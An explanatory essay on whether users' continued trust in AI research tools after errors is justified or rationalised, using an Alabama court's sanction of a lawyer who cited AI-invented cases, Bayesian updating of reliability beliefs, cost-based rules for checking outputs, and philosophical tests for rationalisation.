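# Justified and rationalised trust in AI systems after errors

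## What does it mean to keep trusting an AI system after it errs?

Users often keep trusting an artificial intelligence (AI) system after it has given them a wrong answer. Their trust is justified if the available evidence supports it and they hold it because of that evidence. For example, a research tool with a long record of good answers is probably still a good tool after one mistake. Trust is rationalised if users maintain it with reasons found afterwards, and something other than evidence, such as pride in having picked the system, made them look for those reasons and readily accept them. The two are hard to tell apart, largely because continued use looks about the same from outside in both cases.

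A court case from Alabama illustrates the difficulty. In April 2026 the state's Supreme Court sanctioned W. Perry Hall, a lawyer acting for two grandchildren in a family dispute over an inheritance. McCool (2026), writing for the court in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, went through Hall's two briefs citation by citation. The opening brief cited six cases that opposing counsel could not find, and it attributed quotations to real cases that do not contain them. These appeared to be "hallucinations", the usual name for false material that an AI system presents as fact. Opposing counsel pointed all this out in the responding brief.

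Hall answered in a single footnote to his reply. He conceded that the opening brief had misquoted two journal articles, attributed the errors to his "first use of an AI research tool", accepted responsibility for not checking, and added, "The mistake will not recur." In the next sentence he restated his legal argument and listed authorities for it, two of which do not exist. Opposing counsel had already flagged one of them, *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*. The other, *Hughes v. Glover*, was new, and Hall cited it on four other pages of the same brief.

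Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes this as a lawyer promising not to repeat an error after learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, and one of the Alabama justices, Greg Cook's concurring opinion aside, 

took a harsher view: Justice Mendheim wrote that Hall had not accepted responsibility at that point. Cook, like the magazine, treated the footnote as an apology for hallucinated cases. Hall had in fact conceded less than that. He apologised for two misquoted articles and passed over the missing cases, so the footnote leaves open whether he had yet taken in that they were fake.

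By a hearing in February 2026, Hall had admitted that many of his authorities did not exist and that he had improperly used AI to obtain them. The court dismissed the appeal, ordered him to pay $17,200 towards the other side's fees and costs, barred him from filing there without another lawyer's signature, and referred him to the state bar. It made no finding about his state of mind. McCool wrote that the waste was the same whether Hall had acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently. Cook found it hard to imagine how the footnote came about, unless perhaps Hall had also used AI to write the apology.

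Scientific American reports that a court sanctioned at least one lawyer besides Hall the same week for continuing after a warning. It also reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts dealt with AI errors.

### Judging, trusting and relying

The Alabama record establishes what Hall did, which is separate from how he assessed the tool and how willing he was to rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes three things that people commonly call trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's assessment of the system, such as its accuracy or honesty. Trust as an attitude is a willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain. Trusting behaviour is what the person then does, such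 as taking the advice or handing over the task. In the standard model, the assessment produces the attitude, which produces the behaviour. The system's actual trustworthiness influences the assessment, but people can greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

"Reliance" is a safer word for the behaviour. Everett and colleagues define trusting behaviour as behaviour that reflects a trusting attitude, yet they also describe people who act on a system's advice while distrusting it. Reliance just means acting on the output, whatever one thinks of the system. (Some philosophers hold that reliance is all anyone can have towards a machine, since trust in the full sense needs a partner with motives of its own. The attitude that psychologists measure exists either way.)

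A person's assessment of a system does not fully determine their attitude towards it. Two people may agree about how accurate a system is and still differ in how willing they are to depend on it, because one is more trusting in general. Everett and colleagues note that ratings of a system's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust. This difference is the hardest to measure. One widely used questionnaire combines "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system" into a single scale, so a high score could reflect either.

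People's attitudes towards AI can differ from their behaviour. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about getting help with their studies. The students used AI constantly despite thinking poorly of it, and avoided their teaching assistants, whom they thought well of, for fear of looking incompetent. One, who called AI terrible at maths, explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight people describing their own habits is thin evidence, but a much larger study points the same way. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Scott Claessens and colleagues, covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

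People's behaviour can also fail to match their assessment of a system's trustworthiness. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday dilemmas between selfish and generous actions. Participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the same advice influenced them just as much when they believed it came from the model. In a second experiment, participants first interacted with a live model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. Everyone then received advice the researchers had prepared, presented as though the model had just written it. Neither the model's earlier performance nor its judged trustworthiness made a detectable difference to how far people followed this advice.

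That result comes close to the question of trust after errors, though moral advice is a special case. A reader can weigh a suggestion about generosity on its merits, whoever made it, but needs outside evidence to know whether a court decided a certain case in 1963.

### Errors that happen and errors that people know about

An error is an output that is wrong by some standard outside the system. Hall's reply brief contains several kinds. He cited a *Hughes v. Glover* that does not exist. He cited *Ex parte James*, a real case about the funding of public schools, on self-dealing by trustees. He also attributed a quotation to *Kelly v. Connecticut Mutual* that does not appear there, though the case contains a sentence close in meaning. These errors differ in gravity and in how much work it takes to find them. Someone who searched only for the name might miss even the invented case, because there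 is a real *Hughes v. Glover*, from Illinois in the 1890s, on an unrelated point.

A user can therefore remain unaware of an error. Discovering it generally requires feedback from outside the system on whether its answer was right. Users in litigation get an unusual amount of feedback because their opponents have every reason to check, while users in most other work get much less. The psychologist Sophie Nightingale told Scientific American that many users "don't ever get to the ground truth" and so have no reason to question the tool. Their confidence in it can grow despite errors they have never seen.

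Knowing that AI systems make mistakes is different from knowing about a particular mistake. Nearly every lawyer has heard of hallucinated cases by now, but they cannot tell from this which citation on a page is false. A person can also be told about an error without taking it in. Opposing counsel told Hall about *United Services*, and he cited it again. He may have disbelieved them, not read closely, or known about the error and cited the case anyway. In a study of trust after errors, these differences determine what the person was reacting to, if anything.

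### Five explanations of continued reliance

A legal researcher at a small firm might use an AI assistant for months to find cases that support a given point of law. The assistant is usually right, but on Tuesday it cites a case that does not exist. On Wednesday she asks it for more cases. There are at least five possible explanations for why she keeps using it.

She may not have noticed the error. The citation had a plausible name, volume and page number, she pasted it into a memo, and nobody looked it up. Her opinion of the assistant is the same on Wednesday as it was on Monday, but it hasn't been tested, because she doesn't know anything went wrong. Part of Hall's conduct could have the same explanation. Opposing counsel had warned him about *United Services*, but could not have warned him about *Hughes v. Glover*, which first appeared in his reply.

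Or she looked up the case, found nothing, and still rates the assistant highly. She remembers months of citations that checked out and regards this one as a rare failure. Her opinion may have dropped a little, but not enough to change what she does. Whether she is right depends on how good the record was and how much of it she checked, and part of the answer can be calculated.

Another researcher never expected the assistant to be right every time. She relies on it only to suggest cases and looks up each one before using it, so an invented case takes her a few minutes to catch. Tuesday's error gives her little reason to change her routine, which already allowed for such mistakes. Many programmers describe using AI in a similar way. The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour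 a day. Among the 14,304 who answered a question about trusting its output, 48% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions. The survey shows that this outlook is common, but it did not follow anyone through an actual error, so it does not show that the outlook is why people keep using AI after one.

She may also keep using the assistant without thinking well of it. Perhaps she opens it out of habit whenever she starts a search, or perhaps the firm has cancelled its other research service and the memo is due at noon. If the firm bought a second tool, a researcher who had lacked alternatives would probably switch, while one acting from habit might not. In both cases, continued reliance is weak evidence of trust. The same is true of the student stuck at 2 AM and of another student Pal and colleagues interviewed,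 who knew that AI made mistakes, liked being able to use it without anyone judging, and admitted using it "way more than I probably should".

The remaining possibility is that she rationalises. She looked the case up and knows it is false, but she persuaded the firm to buy the assistant and does not want to have been wrong about it. So she looks for an excuse, an explanation of the error that leaves the assistant's general reliability intact. She decides that her question was badly worded, or that this area of law is unusually obscure, and stops looking. The excuse may even be true, since badly worded questions do produce bad answers. Her trust is still rationalised, because she looked for the excuse and accepted it easily due to her stake in the purchase, which is no evidence of the assistant's quality.

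Users will often combine these. The researcher might check most citations, miss one, and explain away another in the same week. Her own account may not help much to tell them apart, particularly when she is talking to someone with power over her. Hall wrote his footnote to a court that was about to rule on his clients' appeal, so it is weak evidence of what he believed about the tool.

The hardest researchers to tell apart are the one who trusts the assistant because of its record and the one who rationalises, having decided to keep using it before she considered the record. Both know that the citation was false, still think well of the assistant, and could correctly tell a colleague that it rarely makes such errors.

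## When does a system's record justify continued trust?

How much one invented case should lower the researcher's opinion of her assistant depends on what she already knew about it. One more mistake should change her opinion little if she had checked hundreds of its answers, but a good deal if she had checked only five. Probability theory gives an exact figure if every answer has the same unknown chance of being right and errors occur independently of one another, like tails from a biased coin. Neither assumption holds exactly for a real AI system, but the simple case is the place to start.

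Bayesian updating means changing a belief by the amount that probability theory prescribes for the new evidence. Under those two assumptions it comes down to a fraction:

new belief = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

In the Beta–Bernoulli model, a user starts with a belief, p₀, about how likely an answer from the system is to be right. The strength of that belief, S, is the number of earlier trials it is worth. She then sees c right answers and f wrong ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this model as a benchmark for how people revise their opinion of an AI assistant, and describes the prior as a tally of imagined past successes and failures. For example, a starting belief of 0.9 with S = 10 is like remembering nine successes and one failure. The new results are added to the tally, and the new belief is the share of successes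 in it, (Sp₀ + c)/(S + c + f).

Suppose the researcher and a colleague who has used the same assistant for longer both start with a belief of 0.9, but the researcher's belief has a strength of 10 and the colleague's has a strength of 100. The same run of wrong answers lowers the researcher's belief much more than the colleague's.

| Wrong answers in a row | Her belief (S = 10) | His belief (S = 100) |
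|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 0.874 |
| 6 | 0.563 | 0.849 |

One failure lowers belief by p₀/(S + 1), while one success raises it by (1 − p₀)/(S + 1). At 0.9, then, a failure counts nine times as much as a success, and it takes nine right answers to make up for one wrong one, whatever the prior strength. A marked drop after a single error can be entirely correct. (In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people on average moved only about half as far as the formula prescribes.)

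### Whether to check the next answer

A user who thinks less of the assistant need not change how she uses it. Suppose checking an answer takes 15 minutes and catches every error, while an uncaught error loses her 100 minutes later. If she skips the check, her expected loss is 100 minutes times the chance that the answer is wrong. Skipping is worthwhile only if that loss is less than 15 minutes, so her confidence that the answer is right has to exceed 0.85. In general, if checking takes time k and an uncaught error loses her time L, the threshold is 1 − k/L. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same rule for readers of scientific papers, who must decide from an author's reputation whether to verify a result or trust it.

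Before Tuesday, both researchers were above 0.85 and could reasonably skip the check. After the invented case, she can expect to lose 18.2 minutes by skipping it, and he can expect to lose 10.9. They saw the same error and started from the same belief, but she should now start checking and he can reasonably continue to skip it. With these numbers, anyone whose prior strength is above 17 can keep skipping the check after one failure, and he can do so after five in a row.

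Whether a user should check an assistant's work depends as much on the stakes as on how reliable the user believes the assistant to be. The Alabama court ordered Hall to pay $17,200. If looking up a citation takes $20 of a lawyer's time, and only one uncaught false citation in fifty leads to a penalty that size, the expected loss L from an uncaught false citation is still $344 and the threshold is 0.94. For court filings, then, both researchers should have been checking all along, however well founded their opinion of the assistant. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

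Kuhle notes that a check may catch only some share of errors. If we call that share η, the threshold becomes 1 − k/(ηL).

If the check catches only half of all errors, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and the researcher at 0.818 can skip it again, because it now catches too few errors to justify the effort. Searching only for the name *Hughes v. Glover* would have been this kind of unreliable check. Asking a second AI system also takes little effort, but it may repeat the mistake. Kuhle cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

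The threshold rule also treats every answer alike. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that scores how likely each answer is to be right. If the scores are accurate on average, the best policy is to accept answers above an upper cut-off, reject those below a lower one, and run a full check on the rest. A researcher who can tell a doubtful citation from a solid one can therefore check selectively. She could not do this with only an overall belief of 0.9.

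Skipping checks also stops her from learning about the assistant's reliability. The colleague at 0.891 will stay at 0.891 however bad the assistant becomes, unless somebody else finds its errors. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose addresses this by sending a small random share of confidently accepted answers for a full check.

### Errors that cluster

A system's average reliability can differ greatly from its reliability on a particular task. Biswas and colleagues scripted one assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Its average of 60% overstates its accuracy on grammar by 30 percentage points and understates its accuracy on images by the same amount.

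Suppose 80 of the colleague's hundred checked answers were about contracts, with 76 right, and 20 were about inheritance, with 14 right. The overall figure is still 0.9. If the invented case appeared in an answer about inheritance, his confidence in inheritance answers should fall from 0.70 to 0.67, and his confidence in contract answers can stay at 0.95. He has good grounds for discounting the error when he next asks about a contract. But he should already have been checking the inheritance answers, since only 70% of them had been right.

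A system's record in one area is usually partial evidence of how it will do in another. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a model in which each task has its own success rate, and a separate number sets how tightly these rates cluster around a general one. When someone moves to a new task, that number takes the place of S. A thousand good answers elsewhere may establish that 0.9 is the right starting belief, but if areas of law differ a lot, the strength of that belief in a new area could still be only 10. Generalising too freely is most dangerous when mistakes are serious. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that, in such cases, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them.

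Dividing a system's record into categories is open to abuse. A researcher who creates a new category for every error, such as "wills with two trustees and a missing codicil", can always keep the rest of the record free of errors. A separate category needs support besides the error itself, such as a lower success rate in that area before the error.

A record of past errors shows which tasks to avoid only if the failures follow a pattern. One system might always fail on the same tenth of tasks, while another fails one time in ten on everything. Both are 90% accurate, but only the first has particular tasks that users can avoid. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run. The tasks were general research and customer service, so the result may not carry over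 to law, but it is a reason to doubt that an error was caused by the topic.

A record also contains less information than its number of checked answers suggests if many of them came from near-identical questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on tests of language models. Forty programming tasks from two code repositories gave as much information as about 26 drawn at random, a modest loss. The loss was far greater for school maths problems generated from templates, because results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The textbook correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation. With that correlation, a hundred answers in ten groups of ten give as much information as about 13 independent ones. If the colleague's record were clustered like this,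 one failure would take him to 0.836, and he too should start checking.

Failures can also share a cause. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that perfectly correlated results within a group count as a single observation. If three invented cases in one memo all came from one misreading of the question, the researcher's belief should fall to 0.818, as it would after one failure, and not to 0.692, as it would after three. Counting them as one mistake can be sound, but anyone who does so has to count repeated successes the same way.

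### Errors that reveal more than others

The formula gives every failure equal weight, but some errors are much stronger signs of a bad system. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that her assistant is sound and gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a 20% chance that it is poor and gets 30% wrong. Her overall belief that an answer will be right is again 0.9. A poor assistant is six times as likely to make an error. If she learns only that hers has made one, the chance that it is sound halves to 40%, and her overall belief falls to 0.80.

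Now suppose that poor tools invent a case in 3% of answers and sound ones in only 0.1%. If her tool invents a case, the chance that it is sound falls to about 12%, and her belief drops to 0.73. But if her question was so ambiguous that both kinds of tool would get it wrong equally often, she can't learn from the error which kind she has, and her belief should stay at 0.9. These percentages are made up, but in general an excuse matters as evidence to the extent that a good system would make the error about as often as a bad one.

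Judging which errors are revealing is hard, because experience with people can mislead. A pupil who fails an easy sum is probably weak at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 maths problems and found no correlation between its success and how hard people found them. For that model, now an old one, a mistake on an easy problem was no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. The researcher may feel that no competent assistant could invent a case, but she needs to know how often otherwise reliable assistants do. (People don't always draw the inference anyway: Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.)

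### Records from an earlier version

Companies often replace their models, sometimes without changing the name. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of five small models on six sets of questions. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the newer versions wrongly answered between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the older ones had got right. The worst case was an update of the Mistral model on maths problems, where 248 of 449 previously correct answers became wrong even though average accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. The models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not transfer, but a higher average doesn't guarantee that a new version will still correctly answer the questions the old one got right.

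Users may not know when a system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the service may have changed without notice. The trial was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

A simple way to allow for a new version is to give the old results less weight. Suppose the colleague's record after Tuesday is 90 right and 11 wrong, and he decides that each old result is worth a tenth of a new one. The record then counts as 9 right and 1.1 wrong. His belief is still 0.891, but its strength has dropped from 101 to about 10, and one error from the new version would lower the belief to 0.811.

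"That was the old version" is a weaker defence of continued trust than it sounds, because a user who discounts the old version's error must also discount its successes. The user's estimate of the system's reliability then stays the same but becomes less certain. To raise that estimate, the user needs separate evidence that the new version is better at their kind of question.

### The human alternative

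Whether the researcher should keep using a system also depends on what she would do without it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) compares doing a task oneself with handing it to an AI system, checking the result and redoing it if it is wrong. Suppose the researcher needs 60 minutes to find a case herself, and asking the assistant takes almost no time. If her belief that an answer is right is 0.818, she spends 15 minutes checking it and has an 18.2% chance of spending another 60 finding the case herself, for an average of about 26 minutes. Working without the assistant would be faster only if her belief fell below 0.25. An error that gives her reason to check its answers may therefore be far from enough reason to stop using it.

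That calculation assumes that her own work is free of errors. Dreyfuss and Raux selected two groups of maths problems, an easy one on which people were right 78% of the time and a hard one on which they were right 23% of the time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. They chose the groups to tempt participants into using the AI too widely, so the contrast is sharper than usual. On the hard problems, someone who starts with a 66% estimate of the AI's accuracy and a prior strength of 10, then sees three failures in a row, should still estimate its accuracy at 51%, more than twice the human rate. On the easy problems, a person is the better choice even if the AI has made no new mistakes.

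### What earns a starting belief

All these results depend on p₀ and S, and the formula accepts any values for them. With a starting belief of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.85, a person can defend skipping checks after f failures in a row by claiming a prior strength S above 17f. For twenty false citations in a row, S would have to be above 340. Someone who claims a prior that strong has updated correctly, but their trust is still unjustified if they had no evidence to support that prior.

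The clearest way to justify a prior is to start with a very weak one and count checked answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend starting by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which corresponds to p₀ = 0.5 and S = 2. Nine right answers out of ten then give a belief of 0.833, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 98%. Ninety out of a hundred give 0.892. By this calculation, the colleague's confidence is about right. If the researcher had only ten checked answers, she should have been checking even before the invented case.

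Only checked answers belong in the count. Suppose she received a hundred answers, checked ten and found one error. She has nine successes and one failure, so after one more failure her estimate would be 0.818. If she had counted the 90 unchecked answers as successes, it would be 0.98. Months of use without noticing a problem add little to S, the number of successes, if nobody checked the answers, though they can feel like a long record.

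Other people's tests can help justify trust, but they should count for less. Bowyer and colleagues observe that large benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, generally do not represent the work people use the models for. A score from thousands of benchmark questions may measure a model's accuracy on the benchmark very precisely and still be weak evidence of its accuracy on inheritance law in Alabama.

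People's starting beliefs about a system depend partly on their inclination to trust automation in general, which is not evidence about that system. Biswas and colleagues measured this inclination on a five-point scale before participants had seen any answers. Each extra point was associated with a starting belief 8.4 percentage points higher, so two people two points apart on the scale would begin about 17 percentage points apart. If both have a prior strength of 10, seeing the same ten results halves that gap. If both have a prior strength of 100, the same results leave a gap of more than 15 percentage points.

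Researchers can measure prior strength before an error happens. Biswas and colleagues asked people in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Under the formula, the gap between the two replies equals 1/(S + 1), where S is prior strength, so replies of 0.909 and 0.818 imply a strength of 10. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*, they could use the replies in only 440 of 720 cases, and they assumed a strength of 10 in another 216. Where the method works, it stops people from claiming a stronger prior once they have an error to explain. It cannot show whether the prior they stated was justified, or whether they hold it because of the evidence.

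## How does rationalised trust differ from genuine trust?

A researcher who trusts her AI assistant because of its record can hold the same opinion of it as one who rationalises her trust. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) explains what goes wrong when people rationalise and offers two tests for spotting it.

Several philosophers hold that genuine trust, such as that between close friends, also leads people to dismiss bad news. If so, dismissing bad news can't alone distinguish rationalised trust from genuine trust.

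### How rationalisation works

In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's main example, Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller hands her a $20 bill in change when he meant to give her $1. She notices at once and wants to keep it. She tells herself that someone who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers. She also tells herself that his papers were wet a couple of times last week, so this makes them even, and that surely almost everyone keeps the money when this happens. If she had watched a stranger pocket the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

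Dana wants the money. Her wish has no bearing on whether she may keep it, but it makes her favour the conclusion that she may. She then looks for a justification and, because of the wish, accepts flimsy reasons she would otherwise have rejected. Finally, she settles on reasons that leave out the wish. Anything that influences reasoning in this way is a distorting factor. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's other examples include racial bias, dislike of admitting wrongdoing, and overcommitment to what one said yesterday.

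The researcher who chose the assistant can go through the same steps. After the invented case, pride leads her to examine the wording of her own question rather than last month's unchecked citations. She blames a bad prompt and never mentions the purchase. A colleague may convince her that the prompt was fine, but she will probably look for another reason to trust the assistant, because her trust never depended on the prompt.

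Rationalising requires some sincerity. If a researcher tells a partner at her firm that her prompt was bad while privately thinking the assistant is useless, she is lying about her trust. For Schwitzgebel and Ellis, she has to accept, at least for a while, that the bad prompt supports her confidence. *Rationalization as performative pretense* (2015) gives a rival account, in which people who rationalise weigh considerations that they know to be irrelevant or inconclusive. Nearly all philosophers think nobody can consciously decide what to believe on grounds they regard as irrelevant to its truth, so the paper explains rationalising as a kind of pretence. The difference could matter in practice, because a researcher who is half pretending would presumably look up a citation before risking her career on it, while one who has convinced herself might not.

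Someone who rationalises her trust in an AI system may not know she is doing it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that biased reasoning can feel like a conscientious weighing of both sides, and psychologists find that people generally think they are less biased than others. If she examines her reasoning and finds no bias, she may only become more confident in it, so her feeling that she was fair to the evidence doesn't show much about whether she was. Her critics can be biased too, and a colleague who never liked AI can accuse her of rationalising as an easy way to dismiss what she says.

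### Reasoning after the fact

Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often legitimate. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study, by an ice cream manufacturers' group, which finds that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to people's lives. A sensible reader expects the study to be bad, looks for the flaw, and accepts fairly light evidence of having found it. The reader is biased, but what they already know about such groups and about ice cream is good evidence that justifies the bias.

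The colleague has checked a hundred of his assistant's answers and found 90 of them right. When the assistant produces something absurd, he suspects that his question was at fault, rereads it, and finds a phrase that the assistant could have misread. Like the proud researcher, he started from a conclusion and searched for support, but he favours that conclusion because of the assistant's record.

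A person's reasons can also improve. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe "basis shifting", in which someone starts out biased, investigates, and happens to find fully satisfactory grounds for what she already thought. Suppose the proud researcher checks all her old citations to prove a doubter wrong and finds that nearly all are correct. If her confidence now depends on that result, she is no longer rationalising. She would still be rationalising if she had checked only the citations she expected to be right.

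A fair inference can also rest on a rationalised belief. Dana might later see a man named Julio keep extra change at a café and reason that he is entitled to it, since she was entitled to the newspaper money. She has no stake in Julio's change and her inference is fair, but she rationalised her belief about the newspaper money. Similarly, the researcher might talk herself into a starting belief of 0.9 in the spring and then update it correctly after every error in the autumn. Someone who examined only those updates would find nothing wrong.

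### Two tests for "my prompt was bad"

Both of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's tests ask what would have happened if something had been different:

- **Test A** takes away the justification. Would the person have stayed about as confident anyway, either by offering some other justification or by giving up on justifying it?
- **Test B** takes away the preference. Would the person then have found the justification insufficient for that much confidence?

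A yes to either question points towards rationalisation.

For Test A, suppose the researcher checks the log and finds that her prompt was perfectly clear. In the earlier example, a hopelessly ambiguous question would have left her belief at 0.9, while an ordinary error would have cut it to 0.80. If she really relied on the excuse that her question was ambiguous, her belief will now drop to about 0.80. If it stays at 0.9 and she argues instead that inheritance law is unusually obscure, she is probably rationalising.

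The same test can mislead if applied to her colleague. He may also have blamed the prompt and then found that it was clear. But with his longer record, one unexcused failure should barely lower his confidence. His justification was always that record, and he mentioned the prompt because somebody asked him about the error. To apply Test A to him properly, one would have to ask whether he would be as confident without that record, after checking only five answers.

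For Test B, suppose the researcher knew just as much about the assistant but had no part in buying it. Would she still have thought a bad prompt explained the error well enough to leave her confidence at 0.9? It may help to imagine another firm's assistant, with the same record, inventing a case in reply to the same prompt. If she would say that a decent research tool should have coped with the wording, she is applying Dana's double standard. If she would excuse the other assistant just as readily, pride probably isn't why she accepts the excuse.

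Schwitzgebel and Ellis call these tests diagnostic, meaning that they give signs of rationalisation but don't define it. Someone who is rationalising can still pass either test. They can pass Test A because even a strongly motivated person may give up a conclusion when no halfway plausible excuse is left, and they can pass Test B by stumbling on an excellent reason. For example, if the prompt was so garbled that any fair judge would blame it, the researcher would have accepted that explanation even without her pride, although her pride is what led her to it.

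Honest people can fail the tests too. The colleague fails Test A if we mistake his excuse for his justification. Someone could fail Test B because she likes her assistant so much that she has read everything she can find about how prompts go wrong, and so correctly recognises that her own prompt was the kind that causes trouble. Had she not liked the assistant, she would not have done the reading, and the excuse would not have satisfied her. But her liking led her to real evidence rather than distorting her judgement. Experiments built on these tests have to allow for such cases.

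Rationalisation also comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that someone whose preference has made her only slightly too confident is fully rationalising, and they see no sharp line between her and Dana. But a slight excess can still matter. Under the checking rule from the last section, with a threshold of 0.85, a researcher who should be 0.84 confident but has raised her confidence to 0.86 will stop looking up citations. Small biases can also add up if she is a little too generous in judging how clear the prompt was, how unusual the topic was, and how many old answers she checked.

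### Having evidence and using it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* distinguishes between having good enough reason to believe something (propositional justification) and believing it for that reason (doxastic justification). A person who has excellent evidence for a belief but holds it out of wishful thinking has only propositional justification. Justified trust needs both kinds.

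Whether the trust is accurate is a separate matter, as four versions of the researcher show.

| | Evidence keeps her trust going | Pride in the purchase keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant is as reliable as she thinks** | She checked a hundred answers, found 90 right, and trusts it for that reason. | She has the same record, but would have excused the failures however many there were. |
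| **The assistant is less reliable than she thinks** | She checked a fair sample, which happened to go unusually well. | She checked little, explained away each failure, and the assistant is poor. |

Rationalised trust does no harm at first if it is accurate. The researcher at the top right has an accurate opinion of the assistant and relies on it about as much as she should. But when the company replaces the model with a worse one, she will find excuses for the worse results, whereas someone who trusts the assistant because of its results will lower their opinion of it.

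A short record can easily lead to honest but mistaken trust. An assistant that is right only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten answers right. A new user who sees it get nine out of ten right should, as in the last section, be about 83% confident in the next answer. Her estimate is 13 percentage points too high, even though she reasoned correctly from what she saw.

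Trust can also be unjustified without being rationalised. Someone who counts 90 unchecked answers as successes has made a reasoning mistake, but she may have had no stake in the outcome. Finding that a user trusts an assistant more than the evidence warrants therefore doesn't show that she rationalised.

Forgetting makes the two kinds of trust even harder to tell apart. The encyclopedia discusses people who once had good evidence for a belief but have forgotten that evidence. The researcher might have checked every citation carefully in her first year, and now remember only that the assistant did well. If asked why she trusts it, she may make up an answer that has little to do with that first year. This looks like rationalisation, even though good evidence produced her trust. Some philosophers count only the evidence a person can recall, and on that view it is hard to say what justifies her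 trust today.

### Trust that resists evidence

All this assumes that trust should follow the evidence, which some philosophers deny. Suppose a woman hears that her friend has embezzled money meant for the needy. Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, reports Judith Baker's argument that if the woman genuinely trusts her friend, she will tend to disbelieve the accusation without weighing the evidence on each side. Karen Jones compares trust to an emotion, which makes people notice some information and ignore other information. On this view, resistance to contrary evidence is part of trust.

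Both tests then seem to class loyalty as rationalisation. The woman says the accuser has a grudge. If he turned out to have none, she would still believe in her friend (Test A). If he had accused a stranger, the grudge alone would not have convinced her that the stranger was innocent (Test B). Yet most people would hesitate to say that she is doing what Dana did.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis can explain part of the difference. If 20 years of friendship have shown the friend to be honest, the woman has good reason to expect the accusation to be false, and she is like the reader of the ice cream study. But if she is more confident than those years could justify, the extra confidence comes from affection, which is not evidence about where the money went. Baker responds by reconsidering the standards for rational belief, so that a friend's belief may be rational even then. They disagree about whether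 friendship can entitle someone to believe more than the evidence supports.

Keren tries to explain the resistance without changing those standards. If a speaker asks us to take her word for something, and we do, she can't criticise us for not weighing all the other evidence first. Trusting her means believing she is trustworthy and treating this as a reason not to take certain precautions, such as reopening the question ourselves. The belief in her trustworthiness can rest on evidence in the ordinary way. On this account, people who trust resist new evidence partly because they have a reason not to go over it.

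According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Russell Hardin thinks that a rational person estimates how likely someone is to be trustworthy and corrects the estimate as new evidence comes in. The entry gives two objections to this view. The first is that someone who is always open to evidence against a friend never trusts the friend completely. The second is that people often trust for reasons they could not list, such as body language or a long and complicated history with other people.

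Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, attacks a different defence of resistance, which is that trust is valuable and so worth keeping up. She discusses a drama exercise in which someone closes her eyes and falls backwards for others to catch. A participant who doubts that they will catch her may still decide to fall, because it would be good for the group. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and argues that it is less than full trust, which requires believing that they will catch her. The good of the group is a reason to fall, but it has no bearing on whether anyone will catch her, so she can't believe it for that reason. Likewise, an accused friend wants more than for people to act as if she were innocent. (*Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* adds a reason why: she wants her friend to learn what really happened.) 

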